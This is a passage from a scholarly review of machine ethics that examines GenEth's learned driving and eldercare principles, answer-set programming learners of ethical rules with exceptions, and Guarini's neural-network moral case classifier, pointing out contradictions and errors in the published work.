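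The philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos raise a version of this worry in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the Andersons. They ask whether a finite set of principles could ever be enough for a machine to recognise what is ethically relevant in every circumstance. Susan Anderson replies that, for the foreseeable future, machines will work in particular domains where only a limited number of features matter. Michael Anderson thinks the set of relevant features is probably not infinite, and points out that people face the same problem. Susan Anderson's reply is the stronger one. A few features are plausibly enough for a robot that hands out medicine, but a road is less restricted than the word "domain" suggests, as the driving principle shows.

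### The principle from all six cases

GenEth learned five clauses from the six cases. The Andersons call these clauses disjuncts because "or" connects them. The last column comes from checking each case against each clause by hand.

| Clause | An action is preferable if its differentials are | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane at least 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Collision at least 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Harm at least 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
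| 4 | Speed at least 1 and harm at least −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1 | 1 |

The principle covers all six cases and none of their mirror images. In the Andersons' summary, staying in lane is important, the system should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

Their paper lists the clause that covers each case, but it swaps the clauses for cases 1 and 5. It assigns case 1 to clause 4, which requires a speed differential of at least 1, but the differential in case 1 is 0. It assigns case 5 to clause 5, but taking over from the speeder is two points worse on autonomy and the clause allows only one. Perhaps the software numbered the clauses in a different order from the printed list.

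The six cases don't require clause 2 of this principle, because case 4 also satisfies clause 3. But GenEth's published procedure has no step for removing a clause that later ones make unnecessary.

Clause 4 also covers situations that the training cases don't settle. One is a driver only mildly over the limit, which the Andersons kept out of training and used as a question in their later test with ethicists. If mild speeding gets one point, as in case 3, taking over has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), and clause 4 makes it the preferable action. A clause requiring a speed differential of at least 3 would have covered case 5 equally well and excluded the same mirror images without applying to the mild speeder, so the program's inductive bias determined the result.

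### The driver who swerves

Suppose a person steps into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid them. Should the automated control pull the car back?

On the scale of the training cases, pulling the car back scores +1 for lane, −1 for autonomy and −1 for harm. Leaving the driver alone scores −1 for lane, +1 for autonomy and +1 for harm. Collision and speed are zero for both, as in case 6. The differentials are then:

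- (0, 2, −2, 0, −2) for pulling the car back, compared with leaving the driver alone. Lane is at least 1, so clause 1 makes pulling back preferable.
- (0, −2, 2, 0, 2) for leaving the driver alone, compared with pulling the car back. Harm is at least 1, so clause 3 makes leaving the driver alone preferable.

Each action is preferable to the other. MedEthEx's clauses could also contradict each other in this way, but only outside the dilemma the team built them for. This situation is within the dilemma that GenEth was learning.

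The contradiction is possible because GenEth checks consistency only against the mirror images of its training cases. In the six driving cases, staying in lane conflicts only with autonomy. Even in case 1, where the driver moves out to avoid an object, staying in lane doesn't conflict with preventing harm, because the ethicist gave both actions the same lane score. The training cases therefore never required the program to add a limit on harm to clause 1.

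The Andersons call the principle's verdicts on untested cases "provisional". They say that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding a case does refine it here. If the ethicist enters the swerving driver as case 7, with the verdict to leave the driver alone, clause 1 has to exclude the new mirror image. A harm limit of −1 excludes it, still covers case 2, and removes the contradiction.

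But the same problem remains in other clauses. Clause 2 has no limit on harm either, so it favours a manoeuvre that saves the car from a hay bale by endangering a cyclist, while clause 3 favours the opposite. Clauses 1 and 2 conflict when a driver leaves the lane to avoid a bale. Each conflict needs its own training case, and somebody has to think of it before the car encounters it on the road. There are finitely many combinations of differentials, so a program could search them for conflicts, which seems a better safeguard than waiting for an ethicist to notice them.

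The group later gave a rule for what to do in the meantime. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) stipulates that if two actions are each preferable to the other, then neither is, and there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson says much the same about closely tied duties, which is that when time runs out, the program can choose either. That is reasonable for a real tie. For the swerving driver, it would mean choosing arbitrarily whether to steer at a pedestrian, because the program cannot distinguish an evenly balanced choice from one that its training cases never covered.

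### From advice to a robot that acts

The driving example involves one choice between two actions, but a robot has to choose repeatedly among several as circumstances change. The Andersons use the principle to compare these actions. The robot scores every action it could take, sorts them by ethical preference using the principle, and performs the first.

Anderson and Anderson built a prototype in 2010 on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. As they explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), an overseer entered the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it and the number of hours before that harm would occur, with similar figures for the benefit. The robot used these figures to raise or lower its duty scores as the hours passed.

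The paper also describes a hypothetical, more capable robot, EthEl, in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and EthEl accepts the delay because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later, he ignores a second reminder when he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. EthEl then tells a nurse, because preventing harm now takes priority.

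Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, implemented the approach in a simulated robot and a real one. The robot has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and look for tasks. The project's ethicist used GenEth to develop seven duties, and the learned principle has ten clauses.

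The robot starts from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which is a sequence of questions leading to an answer, uses these to score every action on every duty. The program learned the tree from examples the ethicist provided. So the robot relies on human judgment both for the scores and for which action is better given those scores.

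In an example from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments, every other action scores −1, and the robot gives the reminder. Liao and colleagues work through a harder situation, in which the patient has refused the medicine after the reminder and the robot's battery is full. The scores below leave out two duties on which every action scores zero.

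| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The rows follow the principle's ranking, so the robot takes the first action and warns the patient. Warning ranks above notifying because it intrudes less on autonomy and is otherwise the same. It ranks above seeking a task because it satisfies clause 7, which requires an action to be at least one point better on harm and no more than two points worse on doing good, with loose limits on two other duties.

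Clause 7 sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so any advantage in preventing harm is enough to justify a warning. In MedEthEx, by contrast, a fully autonomous refusal always prevailed, however severe the harm. The difference is partly reasonable, because a robot that calls an overseer passes the decision to a person rather than forcing medicine on anyone. But none of the robot's ten perceptions concerns the patient's reasons. It treats a patient who has thought carefully about refusing the same as one who is confused, although that distinction decided half of MedEthEx's 18 cases.

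The ten clauses can also contradict each other. Liao and colleagues give a second table of scores for the same refusal when the battery is low. In it, charging scores 2 for readiness and seeking a task scores −1. Clause 9 then makes charging preferable to seeking a task, but clause 4 makes seeking a task preferable to charging. The robot's choice doesn't change, because warning is still preferable to both. The contradiction would disappear if seeking a task scored one point lower, at −2, as reminding and engaging do in that table. The −1 may be a misprint.

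### Tracing a decision back to its cases

One advantage of a principle made of clauses, over methods that produce only a large set of numbers, is that people can find out why the machine acted as it did. GenEth stores links from each case to its features and duties, and to the clause it satisfies. When a system acts, its operators can find the clause responsible and the training cases behind it, and offer those cases as a justification by analogy. If a car takes over from a weaving driver, for example, they can trace the action through clause 1 to case 2, an almost identical situation.

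Tracing a clause back to its cases is not always so helpful. Clause 3 comes from the cases of the pedestrian, the hay bale and the drive to hospital, which have little in common except that in each, one action is better at preventing harm. The swapped entries in the 2014 paper are worse, because anyone who followed them from clause 4 would cite case 1 to justify taking the wheel from a speeding driver, when the right action in case 1 was to leave the driver alone.

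The cases a clause covers also explain only part of it. Clause 4 covers case 5, the reckless speeder, but it includes a limit on harm because it has to exclude the mirror image of the drive to hospital. A full explanation would cite the reckless speeder as the reason the system stops speeding drivers, and the drive to hospital as the reason it makes an exception for emergencies.

The eldercare robot could not give such explanations at first. Liao and colleagues say that much of its knowledge was implicit, so they represented it as arguments. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour. If a clause makes a second action preferable to the first, the second gives rise to an argument that attacks the first. Nothing attacks the argument for warning the patient, so the system accepts it. The argument for charging fails because warning defeats it through clause 7,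 and the explanation is that preventing some harm matters more here than staying ready, even with some loss of autonomy. This explains a decision in terms of clauses and scores, but Liao and colleagues leave tracing the clauses back to the training cases for future work.

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) later applied the group's method to verdicts from the public instead of ethicists. It also changes the rule for choosing an action. Liao and colleagues accepted any action that comes first in some ordering, whereas Awad and colleagues accept an action if no other is strictly preferable to it, meaning preferable without the reverse also holding. Researchers first choose features that conflict, such as sparing passengers and sparing pedestrians, and write short stories around them. People then vote on the stories, and the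 program extracts a principle from the votes. The voters can decide how much each feature counts, but not which features they are asked about.

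## Can learned rules have exceptions?

MedEthEx and GenEth learn rules made only of lower limits on duty differentials. Such a limit can exclude an action only for serving a duty too badly, so serving a duty better never makes an action less preferable.

People often want that, but it also means that every feature counts in the same direction in every case, which holists about reasons deny.

### Two jokes in a speech

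A speechwriter has time to cut only one of two jokes. In the first training case, both jokes are harmless, and the verdict is to keep the funnier one. In the second, both mock a guest's stammer and are equally cruel, and the verdict is to keep the duller one because fewer people will laugh at the guest. If the features are funniness and kindness, the differentials in favour of the right action are (1, 0) in the first case and (−1, 0) in the second. But reversing the first case also gives (−1, 0), so the program would have to both cover and exclude it.

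Recording how cruel the jokes are wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the rule would have to favour the less funny of two cruel jokes, which requires an upper limit on funniness.

The designer can remove the contradiction by replacing funniness with two features: harmless amusement, which the program should maximise, and laughter at someone's expense, which it should minimise. The differentials then become (1, 0) and (0, 1), leaving out kindness, which is equal within each pair. But somebody now has to decide whether the laughter is harmless before the program receives the scores, and the program was supposed to learn that distinction. If a later guest enjoys jokes about the stammer, the designer may have to redefine the features again.

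### "Wrong unless"

The alternative is to keep the features and let the rules contain exceptions. *Answer set programming*, a form of logic programming, allows this. Its rules can have the form "H if A and not B", where "not B" means that B can safely be assumed false, normally because nothing in the program implies B. Logicians call this *default negation*. An *answer set* is a set of conclusions that fits all the rules under such assumptions. A program may have one answer set, several or none.

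Suppose a learner receives two cases about a clerk at a call centre. Telling a caller where a customer lives is wrong, and telling a caller when the shop closes is fine. Only the first answer reveals personal details, so the learner forms the rule "an answer is wrong if it reveals personal details". In a third case, the clerk gives an ambulance crew the address of a customer who has collapsed. The recorded facts are that the answer reveals personal details and that there is an emergency, and the answer is judged fine.

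The rule covers this third case, so it needs another condition. A learner restricted to Horn clauses cannot find one, because no recorded fact is true of the first case and false of the third. Someone would have to record that the first case was not an emergency. With default negation, the learner can use the facts it has to revise the rule to "an answer is wrong if it reveals personal details, unless there is an emergency".

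Now another caller asks for a customer's address. Nothing suggests an emergency, so the program concludes that giving the address would be wrong. Then the caller mentions smoke coming from the customer's window, and the clerk enters this as an emergency. The conclusion no longer follows, although the rule is the same. This could not happen with Horn clauses, because new facts can only add conclusions to those already drawn.

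Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and one rule with nested exceptions can replace many rules without them. *FOLD-TR* (2022) describes learners that add an "abnormal" condition to a general rule and then learn what makes a case abnormal. At the call centre, an emergency might make a case abnormal unless the caller has threatened the customer before. The rule about patients' refusals also had a nested exception, since a mistaken belief justified more persuasion unless little was at stake.

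Rules in this format can also rank the jokes. One rule ranks the funnier joke higher unless both jokes mock someone, and another ranks the less funny joke higher if both do. The "unless" keeps the first rule from applying to pairs covered by the second.

### Learning a company's code of ethics

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that answer set programming suits ethics because ethical rules are defaults, which allow exceptions. Their main application is customer service. A company's code may require honesty and confidentiality without specifying what these involve in a particular conversation. The group thinks experts could never write enough detailed rules to cover every situation, so they want a program to learn them from judged conversations.

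In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi gave a learner called XHAIL a case in which a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. This reply is judged unethical. They supplied facts about five answers, verdicts on them (three unethical, two not) and the four conditions a rule could contain, all by hand. Four of the answers are placeholders with names such as "xxx". For each unethical answer, XHAIL builds the longest rule that the facts and permitted conditions allow, then deletes as many conditions as it can while still fitting the examples. It learned that an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and irrelevant.

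In these examples, every slogan is irrelevant and every other answer is relevant, so either condition alone would have fitted. It is unclear why a learner that prefers short rules kept both. The longer rule is better because it lets an employee mention the environment to a customer who asks about it, but no training case supports this exception.

XHAIL learned two more rules from two more cases, one against giving a client's information to someone unauthorised and one against passing on unfavourable information about a competitor, even if it is true. The second rule needs an exception for an employee who knows that the competitor's product is dangerous, but the rule's conditions don't mention danger. The group also wrote by hand a rule that incorrect answers are unethical.

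These rules classify one answer at a time, using facts about that answer. People therefore don't have to score duties from −2 to 2, which Dyoub and colleagues doubt anyone can do, but the rules give no guidance when every available answer is unethical.

XHAIL has to relearn everything whenever a case arrives, so the group also tried ILED, which revises its existing rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, show it working through six cases for a chatbot. These are the first five:

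| Case | Facts about the answer | Verdict | Rule afterwards: an answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health claim, no supporting evidence | Unethical | It is an answer |
| 2 | Supporting evidence | Acceptable | It has no supporting evidence |
| 3 | Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | Unchanged |
| 4 | Exploits emotions, no false belief | Acceptable | It has no supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief |
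| 5 | Neither | Acceptable | Unchanged |

The published steps don't fully fit either reading of "no supporting evidence". The condition could mean that someone has recorded a lack of evidence, as the list of permitted conditions suggests. In that case, the rule after case 2 does not cover case 3, so the program should have changed it. The condition could instead be default negation, meaning that the facts don't include any supporting evidence. The rule after case 2 then covers case 3, but the rule after case 4 wrongly makes the answers in cases 4 and 5 unethical. On the first reading, ILED learned extra conditions here but no exceptions.

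Dyoub and colleagues ran ILED on a small set of examples and left testing on a real chat for future work. In *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics*, Lisi (2020) also describes the group's customer-service examples as preliminary tests. The approach later became part of a multi-agent system for monitoring dialogues, which Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*.

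### The insulin rule

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) gives a clearer example of a learned default. A care home resident asks Hal, an imaginary robot, to take some insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal's human teacher points out that Dave may be diabetic and need it. The learner, XHAIL, receives six observations of residents who have insulin. In three of them, the facts include that the resident is not diabetic, and taking the insulin is acceptable. The other three lack this fact, and taking the insulin is unethical. XHAIL learns that taking insulin from someone is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic.

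This is a sensible default because it protects residents whose condition Hal hasn't checked, whereas "unethical if the person is diabetic" would let Hal take their insulin. People had already decided that diabetes was the relevant factor and that it would be recorded as "known not to be diabetic". Apart from the person and the time, that was the only condition the learner could use, with or without "not" in front, so the learner did not choose the safer default itself. The rule also ignores consent, so it does not forbid Hal from taking insulin from a non-diabetic resident who refuses to give it up.

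In a second example, the default is reversed. Hal learns that taking a resident out is unethical if the resident has COVID-19, so an untested resident may go. Dyoub and colleagues then imagine that Hal refuses to take Sara to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. This refusal does not follow from the learned rule, which requires the positive result and the outing to have the same time. One training observation even marks an outing as acceptable one time step after the resident's positive result. Hal would need another rule about how long a positive result counts.

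Later designs still let people write the rules by hand. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) lets designers write the rules for what is ethical, have the agent learn them from annotated cases, or combine the two. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions, such as "severity is high", can be true to a degree. The design includes learning these rules from data, but human experts write them in the current version.

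### Telling exceptions from mistakes

Some verdicts are wrong, and a learner that has to fit all of them may add exceptions to fit the mistakes. ILASP, a newer system that learns answer-set programs, can instead attach a penalty to each example, which it incurs if it leaves that example unexplained.

*XAI-LAW* applies ILASP to Italian criminal judgments, with about 22 examples for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. One learned rule is that a person who slaps someone causes damage. People wrote the more interesting exceptions, such as the rule that snatching an object is snatch theft unless it involves violence to the person, which makes it robbery. When a known case contradicted their version of the law, they typically added a "not exception" condition by hand. The learning experiments measured running time, not how well the rules predicted new judgments.

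Some of the judgments conflict. A Bari court held in 2022 that neck pain is not an illness, whereas a higher court had held in 2008 that it is. One legal maxim favours the more recent ruling and another favours the higher court, so the program reports a contradiction.

A learner that tolerates errors might ignore one of two conflicting verdicts, which is risky when they conflict because a feature is missing. Suppose the call-centre learner had no condition for emergencies. The ambulance case would then have the same description as the first case but the opposite verdict. GenEth would report a contradiction, and the ethicist would look for the missing feature. An error-tolerant learner could instead treat the ambulance case as a mistake, especially if it had many cases like the first, and keep the rule that makes helping the crew wrong. *FOLD-TR* lists the ability to distinguish exceptions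 from noise as an advantage of default rules, but this can work only if an available condition picks out the exceptions.

*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) extends answer-set learning to rules with degrees of certainty and proves exactly when a set of examples has a solution. A lower degree of certainty is a useful sign that a rule may have exceptions, but it doesn't identify which cases are exceptions.

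### Exceptions that people state

People can also tell a program about an exception. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) represents norms as obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and uses their scope and order to resolve conflicts. If someone forbids clerks to reveal addresses and later permits them to give addresses to ambulance crews, the permission becomes an exception. If the broad prohibition comes second, it cancels the permission completely. A prohibition narrower than the permission, such as one on giving crews the addresses of people in witness protection, is an exception to it whichever comes first. This method needs no training cases, but somebody has to think of the exception.

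*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes simulated agents that learn prohibitions, such as "don't empty the apple orchard", and obligations, such as paying the cleaner within 30 time steps. The possible norms are still rules in a language whose predicates describe the objects in the simulated world.

### Where the conditions come from

All these learners can put "unless" in front of a condition, but only if the condition is in their vocabulary or they can define it from conditions that are. The same limit applies to an "abnormal" condition, which the learner has to define using facts it already has.

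One response is to supply a very large vocabulary and let the learner find what matters. The timings in *XAI-LAW* show why this is difficult. For the articles on beatings and personal injuries, learning from a list of 21 candidate rules took about a quarter of a second. When the program instead generated candidates from a list of permitted conditions, it produced 93,996 and learning took over nine minutes. For some other groups of articles, generating candidates this way would have needed more memory than the computer had. A larger vocabulary also leaves more rules that fit the same few cases, so the choice among them depends more on the learner's inductive bias.

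Language models might suggest conditions that nobody thought to list. *XAI-LAW* asked ChatGPT to encode how tightly an object is attached to a victim's body, which helps separate robbery from snatch theft. ChatGPT instead defined tight attachment by the thief's control over the object. A newer model might do better, but someone who knows the law would still have to check its suggestions.

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) adds a logical check. A language model writes premises to support a moral verdict, and a logic program tests whether the verdict follows from them. In the case of someone who reads a sister's diary, the premises are that diaries contain private thoughts and that reading one without permission violates privacy. Nobody had to add the term "diary" to a vocabulary first. But a verdict can follow from premises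 that lack a necessary exception. One generated explanation includes the claim that traffic rules apply to all drivers regardless of personal circumstances, which makes no exception for the driver in GenEth's example who speeds to get a passenger to hospital.

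## Can a neural network classify moral cases without principles?

The programs described so far all produce rules that a person can read. A neural network produces only a set of numbers, but it can still give verdicts on cases it has never seen. Jonathan Dancy, who rejects even contributory principles, thought such networks might support his view of how people learn morality.

### Dancy's suggestion

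Particularists have to explain how anyone learns to tell right from wrong. People come across a limited number of actions that others call right or wrong, and then they judge new ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that if no principle connects the original actions, it is hard to say what people learned from them. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts that the actions must resemble each other somehow, but denies that only a generalist can make sense of the resemblance. He suggests that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works.

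A neural network consists of units, each holding a number, and weighted connections between them. The input units receive a numerical description of a case. Each *hidden unit* multiplies each number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and converts the total into a new value. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' values, and its number is the verdict. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The program enters a training case, compares the output with the correct verdict, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this until the outputs are close enough to the correct verdicts. Guarini points out that the rules the program follows, such as the one for adjusting weights, are not moral rules.

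Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, set out to test Dancy's suggestion. He took it to mean that a network could generalise to new cases without principles of any kind. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), he explains that he wanted to understand how people reason about ethics rather than build an adviser like MedEthEx.

### Jack and Jill

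Guarini presented his first experiments at a symposium in 2005 and published an account in 2006. In each case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may add motives and consequences. In examples from Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), the verdict is "permissible" if Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, but "impermissible" if he kills her and makes a lot of money. Guarini trained a neural network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 more, and it was fairly good at telling permissible cases from impermissible ones.

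Some of the network's errors depended on whether Jack or Jill did the killing. Wallach reports that the network could acquire a bias for or against one sex unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same permissible and impermissible things. The network represents "Jack" as a list of numbers, like any other phrase, and nothing in that list marks names as morally irrelevant. If Jill commits more of the permissible killings in the training set, the network treats "Jill" as evidence that a killing is permissible.

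The remedy is to enter each case twice, with the names swapped. But this applies the principle that an action is equally right or wrong whichever of the two people does it, so the network learns from cases that somebody has already arranged to fit that principle.

### Contrast cases and changes of mind

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concludes that a network might be able to classify non-trivial cases without principles, but that reclassification is more of a problem. Reclassifying a case means changing the verdict on it after thinking about other cases.

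One way to test a verdict is to find a *contrast case*, which differs from the original in only one respect. Suppose someone judges that Jill acts wrongly when she kills Jack out of revenge, even though the killing saves many innocent lives. If the same person finds the killing permissible when Jill's motive is to defend the innocent, that suggests the motive made the difference. If two cases differ only in that Jack and Jill have swapped places, and the verdicts still differ, the person has probably made a mistake and should change one of the verdicts.

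This requires someone to find the contrast case, identify the difference and decide whether it should matter. That decision seems to involve principles, since "it matters that Jill acted out of revenge" sounds like a contributory standard. The network can't do any of this, because it processes one case at a time and never compares two outputs. Guarini could retrain it with a different verdict, but then he would be the one reclassifying the case. According to Wallach, the network could not derive a principle or give reasons for its verdicts, and Guarini considered such abilities essential for more developed moral machines. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of some kinds of principle.

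A particularist can fairly reply that someone who says revenge made the difference between these two cases need not think it counts against every action. The two cases are otherwise identical, so anything that could alter the effect of revenge is the same in both. Contrast cases show that people have to pick out reasons when they reclassify, which a bare classifier cannot do, but those reasons might be specific to the cases.

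Arguments about real moral questions seldom use such neat pairs. In an example by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson argues that pregnancy resulting from rape is similar enough for abortion to be permissible too, although disconnecting yourself looks like letting someone die and abortion looks like killing. Some people who had judged such abortions impermissible changed their minds.

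Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, aims to explain how two cases can seem alike to someone who gives them opposite verdicts, without taking a side on abortion. Such a person does not contradict themselves, because the verdicts are about different cases. They are incoherent only if they accept that the cases are similar and cannot name a difference that justifies the opposite verdicts. They can remove the incoherence by changing either verdict, naming such a difference or denying the similarity.

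People reclassify cases by comparing a handful at a time. With 100 cases, Guarini counts a million possible statements of the form "case 1 is more like case 2 than like case 3". Checking them all for consistency with a truth table would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. He therefore doubts that people reclassify by making all their verdicts fit together as well as possible. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to automate reflective equilibrium on a large scale.

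### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini built a later version of his network, the Moral Case Classifier, to study the sense that two cases are alike. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes this version, which has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Its vocabulary has 18 phrases, for two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Each phrase has its own list of numbers.

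The program enters a case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", it starts with the numbers for "Jill". The hidden units compute their values, which the program copies to the context units. It then enters "kills", and the hidden units receive the new phrase together with the stored values. The context units act as a short-term memory, so after the last phrase the hidden units represent the whole case. Guarini trained the network to output 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones.

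Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. If motives and consequences could be combined freely, the vocabulary would allow 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 cases, though many would make no sense as stories. Even without the links from the context units, the network has 8 × 24 + 24 = 216 adjustable weights, more than three for each training case. Many settings of the weights probably fit all 59 cases but disagree about others. The choice among them depends on the inductive bias, which comes from the network's structure, starting weights and training method.

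Guarini trained networks in two ways. In *straight training*, the desired output is 0 until the whole case has gone in, and then 1 or −1. In *subcase training*, the network has to classify the case as it comes in. It might have to output −1 after "Jill kills Jack" and then 1 after "in self-defence". Subcase training was always faster, and it worked on some networks that straight training could not train. He used it for all the results below.

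When a network reads a case phrase by phrase, the order of the phrases may affect its verdict. People's moral judgments also show such order effects. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared a network that has order effects with one that does not. The network with order effects learned better and handled noise better, so the mechanism that produces them may be worth having even though the effects are undesirable.

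### What the hidden units represent

The values of the 24 hidden units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where cases that the network represents similarly are close together. To see how the cases were arranged, Guarini used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. He drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours show its values on the first 14 components.

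The first component separates the verdicts, with permissible cases on the left and impermissible ones on the right. Cases generally lie further right the more they involve killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents, and further left the more they involve self-defence, relief from extreme suffering or freedom from an imposed burden. Other components reflect particular features. For example, permissible cases score high on the fifth component if they involve freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives, and higher still if they involve both.

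The network learned which cases were alike as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being given the similarities. Guarini compares this with children, who recognise similarities without much direct teaching. McDowell had held that people can judge new cases after seeing a few examples because they share a sense of what is similar. The network shows that a learner can acquire some such sense from verdicts alone, although the 18 phrases already limit how two cases can differ.

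Guarini gave the network a version of Thomson's comparison. The network learned to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape one as impermissible. He then measured how far one of the killings lay from the permissible cases and from the impermissible ones. In his other 2013 paper, he measures a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, sparing herself nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy.

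He used *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from a group's average relative to the group's spread. If x is the point, μ the group's average and S its covariance matrix (a table of how the dimensions vary, separately and together), the distance is √((x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)). In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose permissible cases average −6 with a standard deviation of 4, and impermissible cases average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 1 is 7 units from the permissible average and 3 from the impermissible average. But its Mahalanobis distances are 7/4 = 1.75 and 3/1 = 3, so by this measure it is nearer the permissible group.

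Jill's killing of Jack was also nearer the permissible cases, though the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini suggests that something similar happens in a person who condemns the abortion but finds the violinist example compelling. Such a person would tend to argue from the violinist to the abortion, because the verdict on the abortion doesn't match the verdicts on the cases nearest it.

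### Do features contribute separately?

Guarini considers three explanations of how killing and freedom from a burden combine. Killing might count in favour of an action and freedom against it, the reverse might be true, or the two might have an effect only together.

He tested the two features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" alone as impermissible, so killing does not generally count in favour of permissibility. He then replaced the action with a meaningless phrase that the network had not been trained on, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this case as permissible. Each feature therefore has its own effect when the other is absent, since killing counts against permissibility and freedom counts in favour.

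Guarini infers from the pattern in the hidden units that features make separate contributions. Adding killing to a case reliably moves it to the right, and adding freedom from a burden moves it to the left. A holist could still say that the two features fuse when they occur together, but Guarini replies that there would then be no reason for the combination to be closer to the permissible cases than killing for money is. He also infers that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, while the weights leading to the output reverse the balance.

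The second part of this inference seems doubtful. The first principal component also describes the hidden units, and the case is on the impermissible side of it. So killing already outweighs freedom in the hidden units, on the axis that best separates the verdicts. A simpler explanation is that the output unit uses one weighted sum of the hidden values, whereas Mahalanobis distance takes account of every direction in which the cases vary, including directions that don't affect the verdict.

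The choice of metric also matters. Under Mahalanobis distance, a case can be nearer the permissible group only because that group is more spread out, as the example with made-up numbers shows. Guarini chose this metric partly because it does not require the cases to follow a normal distribution. He knows of no research on which metric fits people's judgments of moral similarity, and he would accept a better one. His main reply is that a holist would still have to explain similarity without any contributions from the parts, even if a different metric changed which cases count as similar. This is a good defence of separate contributions, because the pattern along the first component does not depend on Mahalanobis distance. It does not support the surprising result about the killing, which might disappear under another metric.

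Another objection is that the case is near the permissible ones only because the training set contained more permissible cases of escaping a burden. Guarini replies that the set contained equal numbers of permissible and impermissible ones. Four training cases and 33 test cases combined killing with freedom from a burden, and all were classified as impermissible. The same numbers of cases combined letting die with freedom from a burden, and all were classified as permissible.

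But the case in Guarini's other paper has two more features: avoiding nine months in bed and avoiding an invasion of privacy. Guarini says there that the case ended up near the permissible ones because the network had trained on many cases with these features and the motive of escaping a burden, and many of those cases were permissible. The equal numbers for freedom from a burden don't rule out an imbalance in the other features, so the case's position could reflect how often Guarini used certain phrases. That wouldn't support the indivisible-whole reading, because the features would still be acting separately.

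Subcase training may also have helped to produce the separate contributions. Every training case included a motive or a consequence, so "Jack kills Jill" was never a complete training case. But if the network had to give verdicts as each case came in, it may have practised on those three phrases many times. It also received corrections as each motive or consequence arrived, which would tend to make each phrase shift the verdict one way or the other. The result would be more telling if a network trained only on verdicts for whole cases developed the same structure.

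### Which holism does this rule out?

The view that a case acts as an indivisible whole is more extreme than Dancy's. Guarini calls it *ultra holism* and argues that it makes learning impossible. If the parts of a case don't matter, no two cases can be more alike than any other two, so a learner would have no basis for extending its verdicts to new cases.

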